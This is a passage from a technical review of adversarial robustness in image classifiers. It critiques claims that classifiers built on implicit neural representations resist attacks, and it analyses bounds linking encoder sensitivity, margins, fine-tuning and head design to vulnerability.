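These figures are high for a model without adversarial training, but the table also gives reason to treat them with caution. Full PGD is the only one of the five attacks that uses the exact gradient of the pipeline, yet TMO and BOTTOM lowered accuracy more at every budget on both datasets. At 32/256, BOTTOM lowered it by 10.5 percentage points more than full PGD on MNIST and 13.9 more on Fashion-MNIST. If rough gradients lead to more harmful perturbations than exact ones, the exact gradients are a poor guide over the distance that the attack travels.

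Shor and colleagues also tested three-dimensional shapes from ModelNet10, which contains computer models of objects in ten classes. They converted each shape to a grid of 15 × 15 × 15 cells, each filled or empty, and let the attacker flip a limited number of the 3,375 cells. The fitted vector has 2,048 numbers and takes 500 steps to compute. This pipeline was less accurate on clean shapes than a classifier that reads the grid directly (73% against 82%), but its accuracy fell more slowly under attack. The attacks left between 66.0% and 72.2% of shapes correctly classified when allowed 10 flips, and between 41.0% and 61.3% when allowed 200.

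Shor and colleagues count it as a strength that accuracy levels off as the attack budget grows, but Athalye and colleagues list the same behaviour among the signs of a failing attack. Under TMO, going from 10 flips to 100 lowered accuracy only from 66.9% to 64.1%. This is unlikely to be due to the classifier's robustness, because ICOP, which had been nearly useless on the flat images, lowered accuracy to 41.0% with 200 flips. Full PGD was not tested here because it needed too much memory.

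### The layer profile

To explain the results, Shor and colleagues plotted the mean difference between activations for clean and attacked MNIST images at each layer, for all five attacks at a budget of 32/256. The difference grows over layers 0 to 9, drops sharply at layer 10, where the classifier begins, and stays low after that. Successful attacks produced about three times as much amplification as failed ones. The profile for Fashion-MNIST looks much the same.

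For comparison, they built a pipeline with an ordinary encoder. They trained an autoencoder with a three-layer convolutional encoder to compress images to 128 numbers and rebuild them. They then froze it and trained a small classifier on the compressed images. On MNIST, this pipeline's accuracy was 98.8% on clean images and 11.28% under attack. The change caused by the attack grew steeply at the entrance to the classifier, where it had shrunk in the fitted pipeline.

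Shor and colleagues take the drop to mean that the fitting weakens perturbations before they reach the classifier, which the revised paper calls "scrubbing". They add that the same effect makes the attacker's gradient vanish as it passes back through the fitting loop.

The profile doesn't support the first part of that explanation. The numbering is ambiguous to begin with, since the shared network has ten layers and the fitting takes ten steps. But Shor and colleagues describe a measurement at each layer and write of growth "within the INR layers" (INR stands for implicit neural representation), so layers 0 to 9 are almost certainly the layers of the network that draws the image. Those layers do not feed the classifier. The vector v goes to two places:

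- image → fitting → v → classifier (layers 10 and up)
- v → fitted network (layers 0 to 9) → redrawn image

The drop from layer 9 to layer 10 therefore compares values in different units from two branches of the pipeline. No signal travels from one branch to the other, so the drop is not the gain of any stage. In the autoencoder pipeline, by contrast, the encoder's output is the classifier's input.

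The growth in layers 0 to 9 is evidence against scrubbing. A clean image and its attacked version share the same weights and pixel coordinates, so these activations can differ only if v changes. If they differ a lot, the perturbation is present in v, which is also the classifier's input. This is expected of a good fit, because a network that accurately reproduces x + δ must also reproduce δ.

The small differences at the classifier are even harder to interpret because Shor and colleagues limited the length of the fitting gradient to 1 for clean training and evaluation. If the fitting takes plain gradient steps of 0.01, ten steps can move v by at most 0.1, so no two fitted vectors can be more than 0.2 apart, even if they represent different digits. They also report using Adam, an optimiser that rescales the steps, and the limit is looser if they used it for the fitting. A change that is tiny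 compared with the drawing network's activations may therefore be large compared with the distance between two digits.

Successful attacks show the same collapse at layer 10. Their perturbations changed the classifier's answer even though the differences in its layers were low, so a low difference there doesn't mean that a perturbation has become harmless.

The perturbations in the two profiles also differ in how often they succeeded. BOTTOM, the strongest of the five attacks on MNIST at this budget, cut accuracy from 97.6% to 69.8%, so it failed on about 72% of the images that the model had classified correctly. ICOP failed on 98%. The attack on the autoencoder pipeline succeeded on almost nine images in ten. Comparing the profiles therefore means comparing mostly failed attacks on one pipeline with mostly successful attacks on another, and some of the contrast would appear even if both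 encoders treated perturbations the same way. The same caveat applies to the t-SNE plots in which the fitted vectors stay separated by class, because the attacked vectors in those plots come from full PGD.

### What BPDA and AutoAttack found

In the revised paper, Shor and colleagues added the BPDA attack, which replaces the fitting step with the identity function on the backward pass. They restarted it from five random points. The table compares the percentage of images still classified correctly under BPDA with the lowest percentage from the five earlier attacks.

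| Data and attack | 4/256 | 8/256 | 16/256 | 32/256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, strongest of the five | 93.9 | 90.6 | 82.1 | 69.8 |
| MNIST, BPDA | 9.5 | 9.2 | 8.7 | 7.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, strongest of the five | 77.0 | 64.0 | 43.8 | 34.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, BPDA | 16.7 | 16.3 | 16.0 | 15.9 |

At the smallest budget, accuracy on MNIST falls from 93.9% to 9.5%, about chance level for ten classes. If the real fitting procedure processed the attacked images, these results show that harmful perturbations of at most 4/256 exist for most of the test set and that the first five attacks missed nearly all of them.

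Shor and colleagues accept this and write that gradient obfuscation is the main obstacle for white-box attacks. They still claim that the fitted pipeline keeps much higher accuracy than conventional classifiers under PGD or BPDA. But their own conventional pipeline, the autoencoder with a classifier, kept 11.28% accuracy on MNIST, more than the fitted pipeline kept under BPDA at any budget in the table.

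AutoAttack was also stronger than the five attacks. At 32/256, it reduced accuracy to 44% on MNIST and 5% on Fashion-MNIST, while the five attacks left 69.8% and 34.1%. Shor and colleagues call the two sets of attacks comparable in strength, which understates gaps of 26 and 29 points. On Fashion-MNIST, AutoAttack also beat BPDA, so even the accuracy under BPDA overstates robustness there.

The BPDA results are odd, though. Raising the budget eightfold lowered accuracy by only 1.9 points on MNIST and 0.8 on Fashion-MNIST. An attack that steers away from the right class should push accuracy well below chance and towards zero as the budget grows. Accuracy here stays around chance, which looks more like the result of a classifier receiving vectors with little information left in them. The smallest budget, 4/256 or about 0.016, is also very small for handwritten digits. The digit network that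 Szegedy and colleagues attacked failed at an average distortion of 0.058 per pixel. If the BPDA figures are right, the fitted pipeline may be much more fragile than an ordinary network.

### An identity between vectors of different lengths

The way the attack computed its gradient may explain part of the puzzle. Shor and colleagues approximate the gradient of the fitting step R by the identity matrix, ∇ₓR(x) ≈ I. But the gradient from the classifier has 512 entries and the image has 784 pixels, so an identity matrix can't map one to the other. Their description of the attack includes no rule for converting between the two lengths. Even if the lengths matched, the identity would be a strange choice, because it suits stages whose output stays close to their input, and a modulation vector doesn't resemble an image.

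Padding the gradient with zeros would be one way to make the sizes fit. The first number in v would then determine the change to the top-left pixel, the second the change to its neighbour, and so on down to the nineteenth row. But the modulation numbers don't correspond to particular pixels, so the perturbation would be close to a random pattern. Random patterns of 4/256 seem very unlikely to cut accuracy to 9.5%, when five attacks, some with very poor gradients, never got it below 93.9% at that budget.

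Another possibility is that the identity replaced the derivative of each fitting step with respect to the step before. The gradient would then be

dv/dx ≈ −η · Σₜ ∂²ℓ/∂v∂x at step t,

which has the right dimensions, does not shrink from step to step, and still tells the attacker how each pixel pulls on the vector. That would be a sensible attack, and its success would fit the vanishing-gradient explanation well. The published formula doesn't settle which of these the code does, or whether it does something else again. Running random perturbations of the same size through the same evaluation would be a quick check. If they also bring accuracy down to chance, the fault lies in the fitting or in the test, and the result has little to do with gradients.

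### The cost to the attacker

Shor and colleagues also argue that the fitting loop makes attacks computationally demanding. In their example, the fitting takes 100 steps, so classifying one clean image takes 1.5 seconds on an older graphics card and an attack with 100 PGD iterations takes 150 seconds. The factor of 100 is the number of PGD iterations. On any classifier, an attack with 100 iterations takes at least 100 times as long as one prediction, and the fitting slows both.

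For the ten-step fitting in the main experiments, the five attacks took between 2.5 and 14 seconds per image, and AutoAttack took 427 seconds. These times make it slow for researchers to test 10,000 images, but an attacker who needs to fool a classifier with only one image can wait seven minutes.

Memory is a more serious obstacle for full PGD, which must store every fitting step. Each step adds about 0.05 gigabytes for MNIST and 0.17 for the three-dimensional shapes, so the 500 steps for a shape would need 85 gigabytes. Implicit differentiation needs less than one gigabyte however long the fitting runs. A BPDA attack that skips the fitting loop in the backward pass should also need less time and memory per iteration than full PGD, although Shor and colleagues describe adaptive attacks as computationally expensive.

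### A second team's test

*Adversarial Robustness of Implicit Neural Representation-Based Classifiers* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, ICML 2026) reports results for five other classifiers of this type. Their input is all the weights of a network fitted to the image in about 5,000 steps. Differentiating through that many steps is infeasible, so Kim and colleagues trained stand-in networks to predict the fitted weights directly from the image, and ran PGD through the stand-ins.

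They trained one of the stand-ins to match the derivative of the fitting as well as its output. To get training data without refitting anything, they changed the fitted weights by a small amount Δθ and redrew the image, which changed by Δx. They then trained the stand-in so that changing its input by Δx would change its predicted weights by about Δθ. The more they emphasized this part of the training, the stronger the attacks became, while clean accuracy stayed the same. This is what one would expect if poor gradients had been limiting the attacks.

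When a differentiable network replaced the fitting procedure, the attack reduced accuracy on MNIST to between 0% and 0.2%. This shows that the classifiers are fragile when such a network supplies their input, but the attacked pipeline no longer included the fitting loop. Kim and colleagues therefore also refitted the attacked images with the real procedure. The table gives accuracy before and after the attack in that second test.

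| Classifier | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inr2Vec | 89.6% → 38.2% | 78.6% → 69.3% | 38.3% → 32.7% |
| DWS | 88.5% → 21.6% | 70.7% → 58.9% | 36.6% → 35.0% |
| NFN | 92.2% → 67.4% | 80.1% → 70.6% | 47.6% → 42.1% |
| NFT | 99.0% → 48.4% | 84.5% → 61.6% | 57.8% → 44.6% |
| ScaleGMN | 97.7% → 73.8% | 83.9% → 75.7% | 56.0% → 50.5% |

Much of the damage disappears when the real fitting is restored, but some of it would disappear even without scrubbing, because the attacker searched for perturbations that fool the stand-in pipeline and the two pipelines differ. A fairer test would be BPDA, using the real fitting in the forward pass and the stand-in in the backward pass. That would take half a million fitting steps per image for 100 attack iterations at 5,000 steps per fit, so the figures in the table are best read as upper limits on robust accuracy.

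Kim and colleagues conclude that these systems "are not safe after all". They report the same weakness on three-dimensional shapes and say that existing defences help little. DWS and ScaleGMN both take fitted networks as input, but DWS lost 67 points on MNIST and ScaleGMN lost 24, so the fitting alone does not determine how much of an attack gets through.

An attack's success also depends on whether the attacker can repeat the fitting exactly. Kim and colleagues assume that an outside attacker would not know the starting point of the fitting. An earlier defence, *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations* (2022), encoded images similarly and relied on the encoding's random seed as a kind of private key, because the stronger generic attacks turned out to need it. A secret like this can slow an attacker down, but it does not remove the harmful perturbations.

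### Measuring the perturbations that worked

Finding out what the fitting does to a harmful perturbation would require following one through it. BPDA produced thousands of harmful perturbations, but the published profiles cover only the five earlier attacks. One would measure at v, because every perturbation must pass through it to reach the classifier. For each image, one would fit the clean and attacked versions from the same starting point, subtract one vector from the other, and divide each of the 512 differences by the standard deviation of that entry over clean images. Doing the same for failed PGD perturbations and for random noise, all at 4/256, would give two references. At the speed that Shor and colleagues report, ten fitting steps take about 0.15 seconds, so one set of perturbations for the 10,000 MNIST test images would take about 25 minutes.

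If the BPDA perturbations move v much further than the failed ones do, the fitting lets harmful changes through and PGD failed to find them. If they move v no further and still flip the answer, the classifier is sensitive to small shifts in certain directions, so a small change in v was never evidence of safety. If random noise moves v as far as BPDA does, that would suggest the fitting procedure is unstable. The scrubbing explanation could still be partly right if harmful perturbations shift v less than ordinary differences between images do, when both are the same size in pixels. The fitting would then attenuate the perturbations, but not enough to protect the classifier.

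## Why the representation and the head can respond differently

A head's output depends on some directions of the representation and not others, so the size of a change in the representation is a poor predictor of whether the answer changes. Suppose the encoder is diag(10, 0.5), which multiplies the first number of the input by 10 and halves the second. Head A outputs yes if the first number of the representation is above zero, and head B outputs yes if the second is. The input (0.3, 0.08) becomes (3, 0.04), so both heads output yes. The attacker can change the input by at most 0.1 in L2 norm.

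| Perturbation | Movement of the representation | Head A's score | Head B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 | 0.04 |
| (−0.1, 0) | 1.0 | 2 | 0.04 |
| (0, −0.1) | 0.05 | 3 | −0.01 |

The perturbation along the first axis moves the representation by 1.0 but doesn't change head B's output. The perturbation along the second axis moves the representation by only 0.05, but this flips head B's decision because its score was within 0.05 of the threshold. The encoder amplified the harmless perturbation tenfold and halved the harmful one.

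### The part of a change that counts

A linear head gives class i the score sᵢ = wᵢ·z + bᵢ, where z is the representation, wᵢ is the class's list of weights and bᵢ is a constant. If the representation changes by Δ, the lead of the chosen class y over a rival j changes by (w_y − w_j)·Δ. The rival overtakes when

(w_j − w_y)·Δ > s_y − s_j.

Only the part of Δ along the difference between the two classes' weights can change the prediction, and it must be large enough to cancel the lead. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) gives the same condition for a linear classifier applied directly to the input, where the perturbation's component against the weights must exceed the margin.

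Dividing the lead by ‖w_y − w_j‖ gives the exact distance from the representation to the boundary between the two classes. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) uses this formula to compare margins. The class with the second-highest score does not always have the closest boundary. If that class trails by 1 and its weight difference has norm 1, its boundary is at distance 1, while a class that trails by 2 with a weight difference of norm 4 has its boundary at distance 0.5.

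Most dimensions of a typical representation have no effect on a linear head. With ten classes, the differences between the classes' weights span at most nine dimensions. If the representation has 512 numbers, changes confined to the other 503 dimensions don't affect any lead, and a random change typically has only about 13% of its length in the nine that matter. *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026) uses this to protect a model's ordinary predictions, by looking for representation changes at right angles to the head's weights.

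A weaker rule needs only the size of the change in the scores, and it holds for any classifier. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) proves that the answer can flip only if the margin is at most √2 times the L2 norm of that change. For example, the smallest change that closes a margin of 2 lowers the top score by 1 and raises another score by 1, and its L2 norm is √2. Meeting this condition doesn't guarantee a flip, since raising every score by 100 is a large change that leaves the margin the same.

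Kalita and Singh turn the rule into a test of whether a prediction will survive harmless changes such as slight rotation or blur. They record √2 times the largest score change for each image in a calibration set, and choose a threshold that few of those values exceed. An image gets a certificate if its clean margin is above the threshold. The probability that an image gets a certificate and its prediction still flips stays below a chosen level, and this guarantee held in all 84 runs. The guarantee assumes that new images and changes resemble the calibration ones, so it doesn't cover an attacker who picks the change.

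### A bound on the increase in loss

Often an encoder exists before anyone has chosen a task for it. Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, ask what the encoder alone can reveal about the robustness of a linear head added later. They measure how far an attacker can move the representation of each image, and call the average the adversarial sensitivity score:

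AS = (1/n) · Σᵢ max over allowed δ of ‖g(xᵢ + δ) − g(xᵢ)‖,

where g is the encoder and x₁ to xₙ are the images. The score needs no labels and no head. (An attacker who doesn't know the head can aim for the same movement.)

Their first theorem limits how much an attack can raise the average loss. For a given set of images,

average increase in loss ≤ C · L(W) · AS,

where C limits how fast the loss can change with the scores and L(W) is a norm of the head's weight matrix W. For the usual cross-entropy loss, C is 2 and L(W) is the norm of the longest weight vector of any class. The proof has three steps:

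1. If no score changes by more than t, the cross-entropy loss changes by at most 2t. The worst case is a true class that loses t while every rival gains t.
2. The score of class i changes by wᵢ·Δ, which is at most ‖wᵢ‖ · ‖Δ‖.
3. The perturbation that raises the loss most may not be the one that moves the representation most, but the second moves it at least as far. Using the largest movement for each image therefore keeps the inequality true, and averaging over the images gives the bound.

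The theorem adds a term for sampling error, C₂ · √(ln(2/ρ) / 2n), to extend the bound from a sample to all images from the same source. Here C₂ is the largest possible loss and ρ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. With n = 10,000 images and ρ = 5%, the term is about 0.014 · C₂.

*Task-Agnostic Robust Representation Learning* (2022) similarly bounds the loss under attack by the sum of the new task's ordinary training loss and a term that depends only on the representation. That term needs no labels, so pre-training can reduce it before the task is known.

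### A condition for an unchanged answer

The second theorem of Nern and colleagues concerns the answer for a single image. The answer y stays the same under every allowed perturbation if the largest movement of the representation is at most

the minimum over rivals j of (s_y − s_j) / ‖w_y − w_j‖.

The proof takes a few lines. After the perturbation, the lead of y over j is

(s_y − s_j) + (w_y − w_j)·Δ ≥ (s_y − s_j) − ‖w_y − w_j‖ · ‖Δ‖,

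because the product of two vectors is never below minus the product of their lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). If ‖Δ‖ is smaller than (s_y − s_j) / ‖w_y − w_j‖, the right-hand side is positive and j cannot overtake. If this holds for every rival, the answer is still y. At exact equality the two scores could tie, so the guarantee strictly needs "less than" where the published theorem has "at most".

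The attacker can move the representation anywhere within some distance of its starting point, but the nearest decision boundary is further away. The theorem guarantees that the attack won't change the answer, whether or not the answer was right.

### Testing the theorems

Nern and colleagues froze two adversarially trained encoders, one trained on CIFAR-100 and one on ImageNet, and trained new linear heads on them, a procedure called linear probing. The new tasks were CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST and Intel Image, which contains photographs of six kinds of scene, such as forests and streets. They used 20-step PGD to attack both the representation and the loss, with L∞ budgets of 8/255 for the CIFAR-100 encoder and 1/255 for the ImageNet one. The table compares the measured increase in loss with the increase the first theorem allows, 2 · L(W) · AS.

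| Encoder → new task | AS score | L(W) | Increase allowed | Increase measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 4.4 | 8.6 | 0.74 |
| CIFAR-100 → Fashion-MNIST | 2.11 | 4.6 | 19.4 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-100 → Intel Image | 1.05 | 3.1 | 6.5 | 0.47 |
| ImageNet → CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 1.9 | 60 | 4.14 |
| ImageNet → Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 2.0 | 213 | 9.4 |
| ImageNet → Intel Image | 2.75 | 1.4 | 7.7 | 0.14 |

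The bound holds in all six cases, but it is loose. In the first row, dividing the measured increase by 2 · L(W) gives 0.08, while the sensitivity score is 0.98, about 12 times as large. In the last row, it is 55 times as large.

For the ImageNet encoder, sensitivity score and increase in loss rank the three tasks in the same order. The match is weaker for the CIFAR-100 encoder, because Fashion-MNIST has more than twice the score of CIFAR-10 but nearly the same increase in loss. Scores from different encoders are hard to compare, because the budgets differ here and because rescaling the representation changes the score even if every prediction stays the same.

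Nern and colleagues therefore suggest comparing an encoder's score on the new images with its score on the images it was trained on. The ImageNet encoder scores 1.27 on ImageNet, so its scores of 15.7 on CIFAR-10 and 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST suggest that its robustness may not carry over to those datasets. The comparison works well when the images change gradually. As they increased the blur on CIFAR-100 images, the CIFAR-100 encoder's score rose from 0.84 to 1.20 and robust accuracy fell from 46.8% to 35.5%.

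The first theorem also gives a reason to keep the head's weights small. When Nern and colleagues added a penalty on the weights, L(W) for the first task fell from 4.4 to 2.1 and the increase in loss fell from 0.74 to 0.46. The increase also shrank for four other tasks and stayed at 0.14 for the sixth. They take this as support for weight regularisation, but a smaller increase in loss need not mean that fewer answers flip. Halving every weight in the head halves all the leads and weight differences, which makes the loss less steep but leaves the answer to every input, clean or attacked, unchanged. They report losses but not accuracies for the penalised heads, so the penalty's effect on robust accuracy is unknown.

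For the second theorem, they counted the images that meet its condition.

| Encoder → new task | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Images that meet the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | 70.9% | 42.2% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100 → Fashion-MNIST | 84% | 56.2% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-100 → Intel Image | 78.5% | 56.8% | 26.3% |
| ImageNet → CIFAR-10 | 92% | 16% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet → Fashion-MNIST | 87% | 0% | 0% |
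| ImageNet → Intel Image | 91.2% | 85.3% | 56.2% |

Every image that met the condition survived the attack. The theorem is proved, so an exception could only have meant that PGD had underestimated how far the representation can move. PGD may still underestimate this, because it finds a large movement but not necessarily the largest, so passing the test doesn't strictly guarantee that an image is robust.

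### Why a sensitive representation does not prove a fragile classifier

Both theorems guarantee that a small movement of the representation causes little damage, but they don't imply that a large movement causes damage. If head B's score in the opening example were 0.9, no allowed perturbation could lower it below 0.85. The image would still fail the second theorem's condition, because the attacker can move the representation by 1.0 along the first axis. The condition must allow for the whole movement pointing at the boundary, although almost none of it can in this example.

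In the first row of the table above, the model still gave the right answer for 42.2% of images after the attack, but only 13.4% of images met the condition. So for at least 28.8% of images, the answer was right even though the condition was not met.

Changing the image size had a more striking effect. The ImageNet encoder is designed for large images, so Nern and colleagues had enlarged the CIFAR-10 photographs from 32 to 256 pixels a side. When they enlarged the photographs only to 128 pixels and trained a new head, the sensitivity score fell modestly, from 15.7 to 12.7, but robust accuracy rose from 16% to 57%. Clean accuracy fell from 92% to 86%.

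They also trained heads to read off four properties of simple drawn shapes: scale, orientation, horizontal position and vertical position. All four heads used the same encoder and images, so they shared one sensitivity score, which was 2.29 for an adversarially trained encoder. After dividing by each head's weight norm to correct for the size of its weights, the increase in error was still five times as large for scale (0.10) as for either position (0.02), so the heads differed in how much of the representation's possible movement affected them. An encoder with random weights had a higher sensitivity score than an ordinarily trained one (29.25 against 23.80), but its normalised increase in error was smaller for scale and vertical position.

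A large response in the head doesn't prove fragility either. Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, attacked eight encoders with linear heads and divided the average movement of the scores by the average movement of the representation. On ImageNet, this ratio was 3.0 for an encoder trained with labels and 9.4 for Barlow Twins, which was trained without labels. Yet Barlow Twins lost 40% of its accuracy under a one-step attack, less than the 49% lost by the encoder trained with labels. SwAV, with a ratio of 17.4, lost 67%. The ratio depends on the scale of each representation, and it includes score changes that don't change any class's lead over another.

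One can remove the looseness from the second theorem by measuring the largest movement along each weight difference instead of in any direction. For a linear head, this gives the exact answer if the attack finds the true maximum. But it amounts to an ordinary attack on the complete classifier and has to be repeated for every new head.

### How far the margin can be trusted

The margin alone can also be misleading, because the encoder's gain towards the boundary may differ between images. With the encoder diag(10, 0.5), the image with the larger score is easier to attack, since an input change of 0.05 is enough to flip a score of 0.5 from head A, while flipping a score of 0.04 from head B takes a change of 0.08.

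Ngnawé and colleagues tested how well the score margin indicates which images are vulnerable in 32 adversarially trained classifiers for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They used FAB, one of the attacks in AutoAttack, to estimate the smallest perturbation that changes each test image's label, then compared the ranking of images by this estimate with their ranking by margin. Kendall's rank correlation is 1 if two rankings agree completely and around 0 if they are unrelated. It was between 0.68 and 0.85 for 30 of the models, so in those the margin is a good guide to which images are vulnerable.

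The other two models had correlations of 0.28 and 0.43. Using small margins to catch 95% of their vulnerable images would also flag about 83% of the robust images, compared with at most 33% in the remaining models. Weak robustness doesn't explain this, because the model with a correlation of 0.43 had a robust accuracy of 63.9%, the third highest of the 19 CIFAR-10 models. When Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small network on the representation to estimate the distance, the correlations rose to 0.57 and 0.62, so the representation held information about the distance that the head's scores did not reflect.

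They suggest that the margin works when the encoder stretches distances towards the boundary by roughly the same factor everywhere. They tested only adversarially trained models because nearly every image is vulnerable in an ordinary model, which leaves little to rank.

### Linear probing and full fine-tuning

The sensitivity score describes a fixed encoder. Full fine-tuning changes the encoder's weights along with the head's, so a score measured beforehand no longer applies. Nern and colleagues compared linear probing, full fine-tuning, and probing followed by fine-tuning, all without adversarial training on the new task. Each table cell gives clean accuracy, robust accuracy and, in brackets, the sensitivity score after training.

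| Encoder → new task | Linear probing | Full fine-tuning | Probing, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | 70.9%, 42.2% (0.98) | 94.2%, 3.9% (8.93) | 93.9%, 1.4% (6.44) |
| CIFAR-100 → Fashion-MNIST | 84%, 56.2% (2.11) | 95.1%, 40% (6.68) | 95%, 36% (4.27) |
| CIFAR-100 → Intel Image | 78.5%, 56.8% (1.05) | 90.1%, 7.5% (6.86) | 89.2%, 27.1% (3.02) |
| ImageNet → CIFAR-10 | 92.4%, 15.8% (15.7) | 98.6%, 38.4% (12.6) | 98.5%, 44.5% (9.8) |
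| ImageNet → Fashion-MNIST | 87.2%, 0% (53.2) | 95.7%, 63.5% (9.0) | 95.6%, 73.9% (5.1) |
| ImageNet → Intel Image | 91.2%, 85.3% (2.7) | 93.9%, 85.8% (3.8) | 93.9%, 85.9% (3.9) |

With the CIFAR-100 encoder, fine-tuning made the classifier more accurate but much less robust. For CIFAR-10, the sensitivity score rose about ninefold. The ImageNet encoder was already very sensitive to small pictures enlarged to its input size, and there fine-tuning lowered the score and raised robust accuracy. A high sensitivity score may therefore be a reason to fine-tune, though the evidence comes from two tasks and a perturbation budget of only 1/255.

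In the first row, probing followed by fine-tuning gave a lower sensitivity score than fine-tuning alone, yet fewer images survived the attack. The head's weights explain this. Its longest weight vector had a norm of 4.42, against 1.31 for fine-tuning alone, which made the product in the first theorem more than twice as large. The loss also rose more under attack, by 14.1 against 8.7. But the product does not reliably predict the increase in loss across the table. For Intel Image with the same encoder, fine-tuning alone had the smaller product and the larger increase in loss.

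Freezing the encoder preserves robustness only if there is some to preserve. Xing, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training*, combined ordinary and adversarial training of the encoder and the head on CIFAR-10, under PGD with a budget of 8/255:

| Encoder training | Head training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 95.5% | 0.1% |
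| Ordinary | Adversarial | 47.7% | 10.9% |
| Adversarial | Ordinary | 84.7% | 42.9% |
| Adversarial | Adversarial | 83.6% | 48.4% |

An adversarially trained linear head on an ordinary encoder gained about 11 points of robustness but lost half of its clean accuracy. The head could rely less on the sensitive directions only by giving up useful ones. Xing and colleagues offer an explanation based on a two-layer network and inputs in which few features are present at once. In their model, adversarial training makes most hidden units each respond to a single feature, so an attacker can tamper only with features that are present. When units mix several features, the attacker can also act through absent ones.

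Results on other data are consistent with this. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) ranks encoders under linear probing, and adversarially pre-trained encoders take the first eight places. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from an ordinary vision transformer and compares seven ways of adapting it, with a perturbation budget of 1/255. It scores each method by the area under its best combinations of clean and robust accuracy. Linear probing scored below full fine-tuning on all five datasets, and both did poorly. On CIFAR-10, linear probing reached 0.06 and full fine-tuning 0.11, while a method that updates only the bias terms in each layer reached 0.21.

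Li and colleagues also tracked robustness during training. On Caltech256, a photograph dataset with 256 classes, robust accuracy under several methods rose to about 25% after about 400 steps and then fell to about 10%, while clean accuracy kept rising to around 90%. The length of training can therefore matter as much as the choice between probing and fine-tuning.

Whether fine-tuning removes a weakness of the encoder also depends on the attack. Çağatan and colleagues ranked their eight encoders by the share of accuracy lost on ImageNet and again after transfer to other datasets. For attacks computed separately for each image, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.79 under linear probing and 0.12 after fine-tuning. For universal perturbations, which use a single δ for the whole dataset, it was 0.83 under linear probing and 0.88 after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning seems to change the weaknesses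 specific to each image but preserve those shared across images, though eight encoders is a small sample for these correlations.

A good starting head helps when fine-tuning is adversarial. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) trains a linear head adversarially and then fine-tunes the whole network adversarially. On Stanford Dogs, a dataset of dog breed photographs, this raised robustness over ordinary adversarial fine-tuning by an average of 23.64 points at a perturbation budget of 4/255 and 11.70 at 8/255.

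### Nonlinear heads

A linear head has the same weight differences for every representation, but in a nonlinear head, the direction that reduces a lead fastest depends on the representation. A change that is harmless for one image may therefore flip the prediction for another. Nern and colleagues say that their theorems don't cover this case. One can still adapt the second theorem by replacing ‖w_y − w_j‖ with a Lipschitz constant for the lead of y over j. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) makes a similar replacement when it bounds the response of a complete classifier by the head's Lipschitz constant times the norm of the linear stage before it.

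The constant has to hold over the whole region that the attacker can reach. Suppose the representation is a single number z and the lead is 1 − 20 · max(0, z − 0.5). At z = 0 the lead is 1 and its slope is zero, but the slope there doesn't guarantee safety, because the lead falls to zero at z = 0.55. A constant of 20 holds for all z, but it guarantees safety only for movements up to 0.05, one eleventh of the true limit. The lead doesn't change between −0.5 and 0.5, so a constant for that region alone guarantees safety for movements up to 0.5.

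*ROAD* (2026) derives a regional upper bound of this kind for a Transformer head by multiplying the largest Jacobian norms of the layers. The bound applies only to inputs in a stated convex set, meaning a set that contains the straight line between any two of its members. As with whole networks, the bound may be much larger than the real response.

One can also move the boundary between encoder and head. Most nonlinear heads end in a linear layer, so one can count everything before that layer as part of the encoder and apply both theorems unchanged. The sensitivity score then depends on the trained head, so one can no longer compute it before choosing the task.

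A nonlinear head isn't necessarily more fragile. Zhu, Zhang and Evans (2020), in *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization*, trained an encoder without labels to keep information about the image even under attack, then compared linear and two-layer heads on it. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the results were:

| Head | Training of the head | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
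|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Ordinary | 50.3% | 11.0% |
| Two-layer | Ordinary | 62.5% | 14.1% |
| Linear | Adversarial | 43.6% | 25.2% |
| Two-layer | Adversarial | 52.3% | 31.5% |

The two-layer head had higher robust accuracy under both kinds of training, mainly because its clean accuracy was higher. Under attack, both heads kept about 22% of their clean accuracy after ordinary training and about 60% after adversarial training. When Zhu and colleagues stopped the two-layer head's ordinary training when accuracy under attack peaked, its robust accuracy was 27.5% instead of 14.1%, with the same encoder. These experiments cover only the heads that were trained, so a limit for every possible head needs a different kind of argument.

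## Finding which stage makes a classifier vulnerable

A classifier's vulnerability can come from a stage other than the one with the largest gain. Suppose every input is a pair of numbers, (1, 0.05) for one class and (−1, −0.05) for the other. The first stage passes on only the second number, the next stage multiplies it by 20, and the head chooses the class from the sign of the result. An attacker can change the answer for (1, 0.05) by lowering the second number by 0.1, because the first stage has discarded the first number.

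The first stage makes this classifier vulnerable, even though its gain here is only 1 and the change is still 0.1 after it. This stage discards the number that separates the classes by 2 and keeps the one that separates them by 0.1, and no later stage can recover the discarded number. A growth profile points instead to the multiplication, where the change grows from 0.1 to 2. But removing the multiplication changes no answer, clean or attacked, because the sign stays the same.

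More than one stage can also be responsible for an error. Suppose two successive stages each have a gain of 4, and the head gives the wrong answer once the change exceeds 1. A perturbation of 0.1 then grows to 1.6 and causes an error. Halving either gain reduces the change to 0.8 and prevents the error, so a test that repairs one stage at a time will identify both as responsible.

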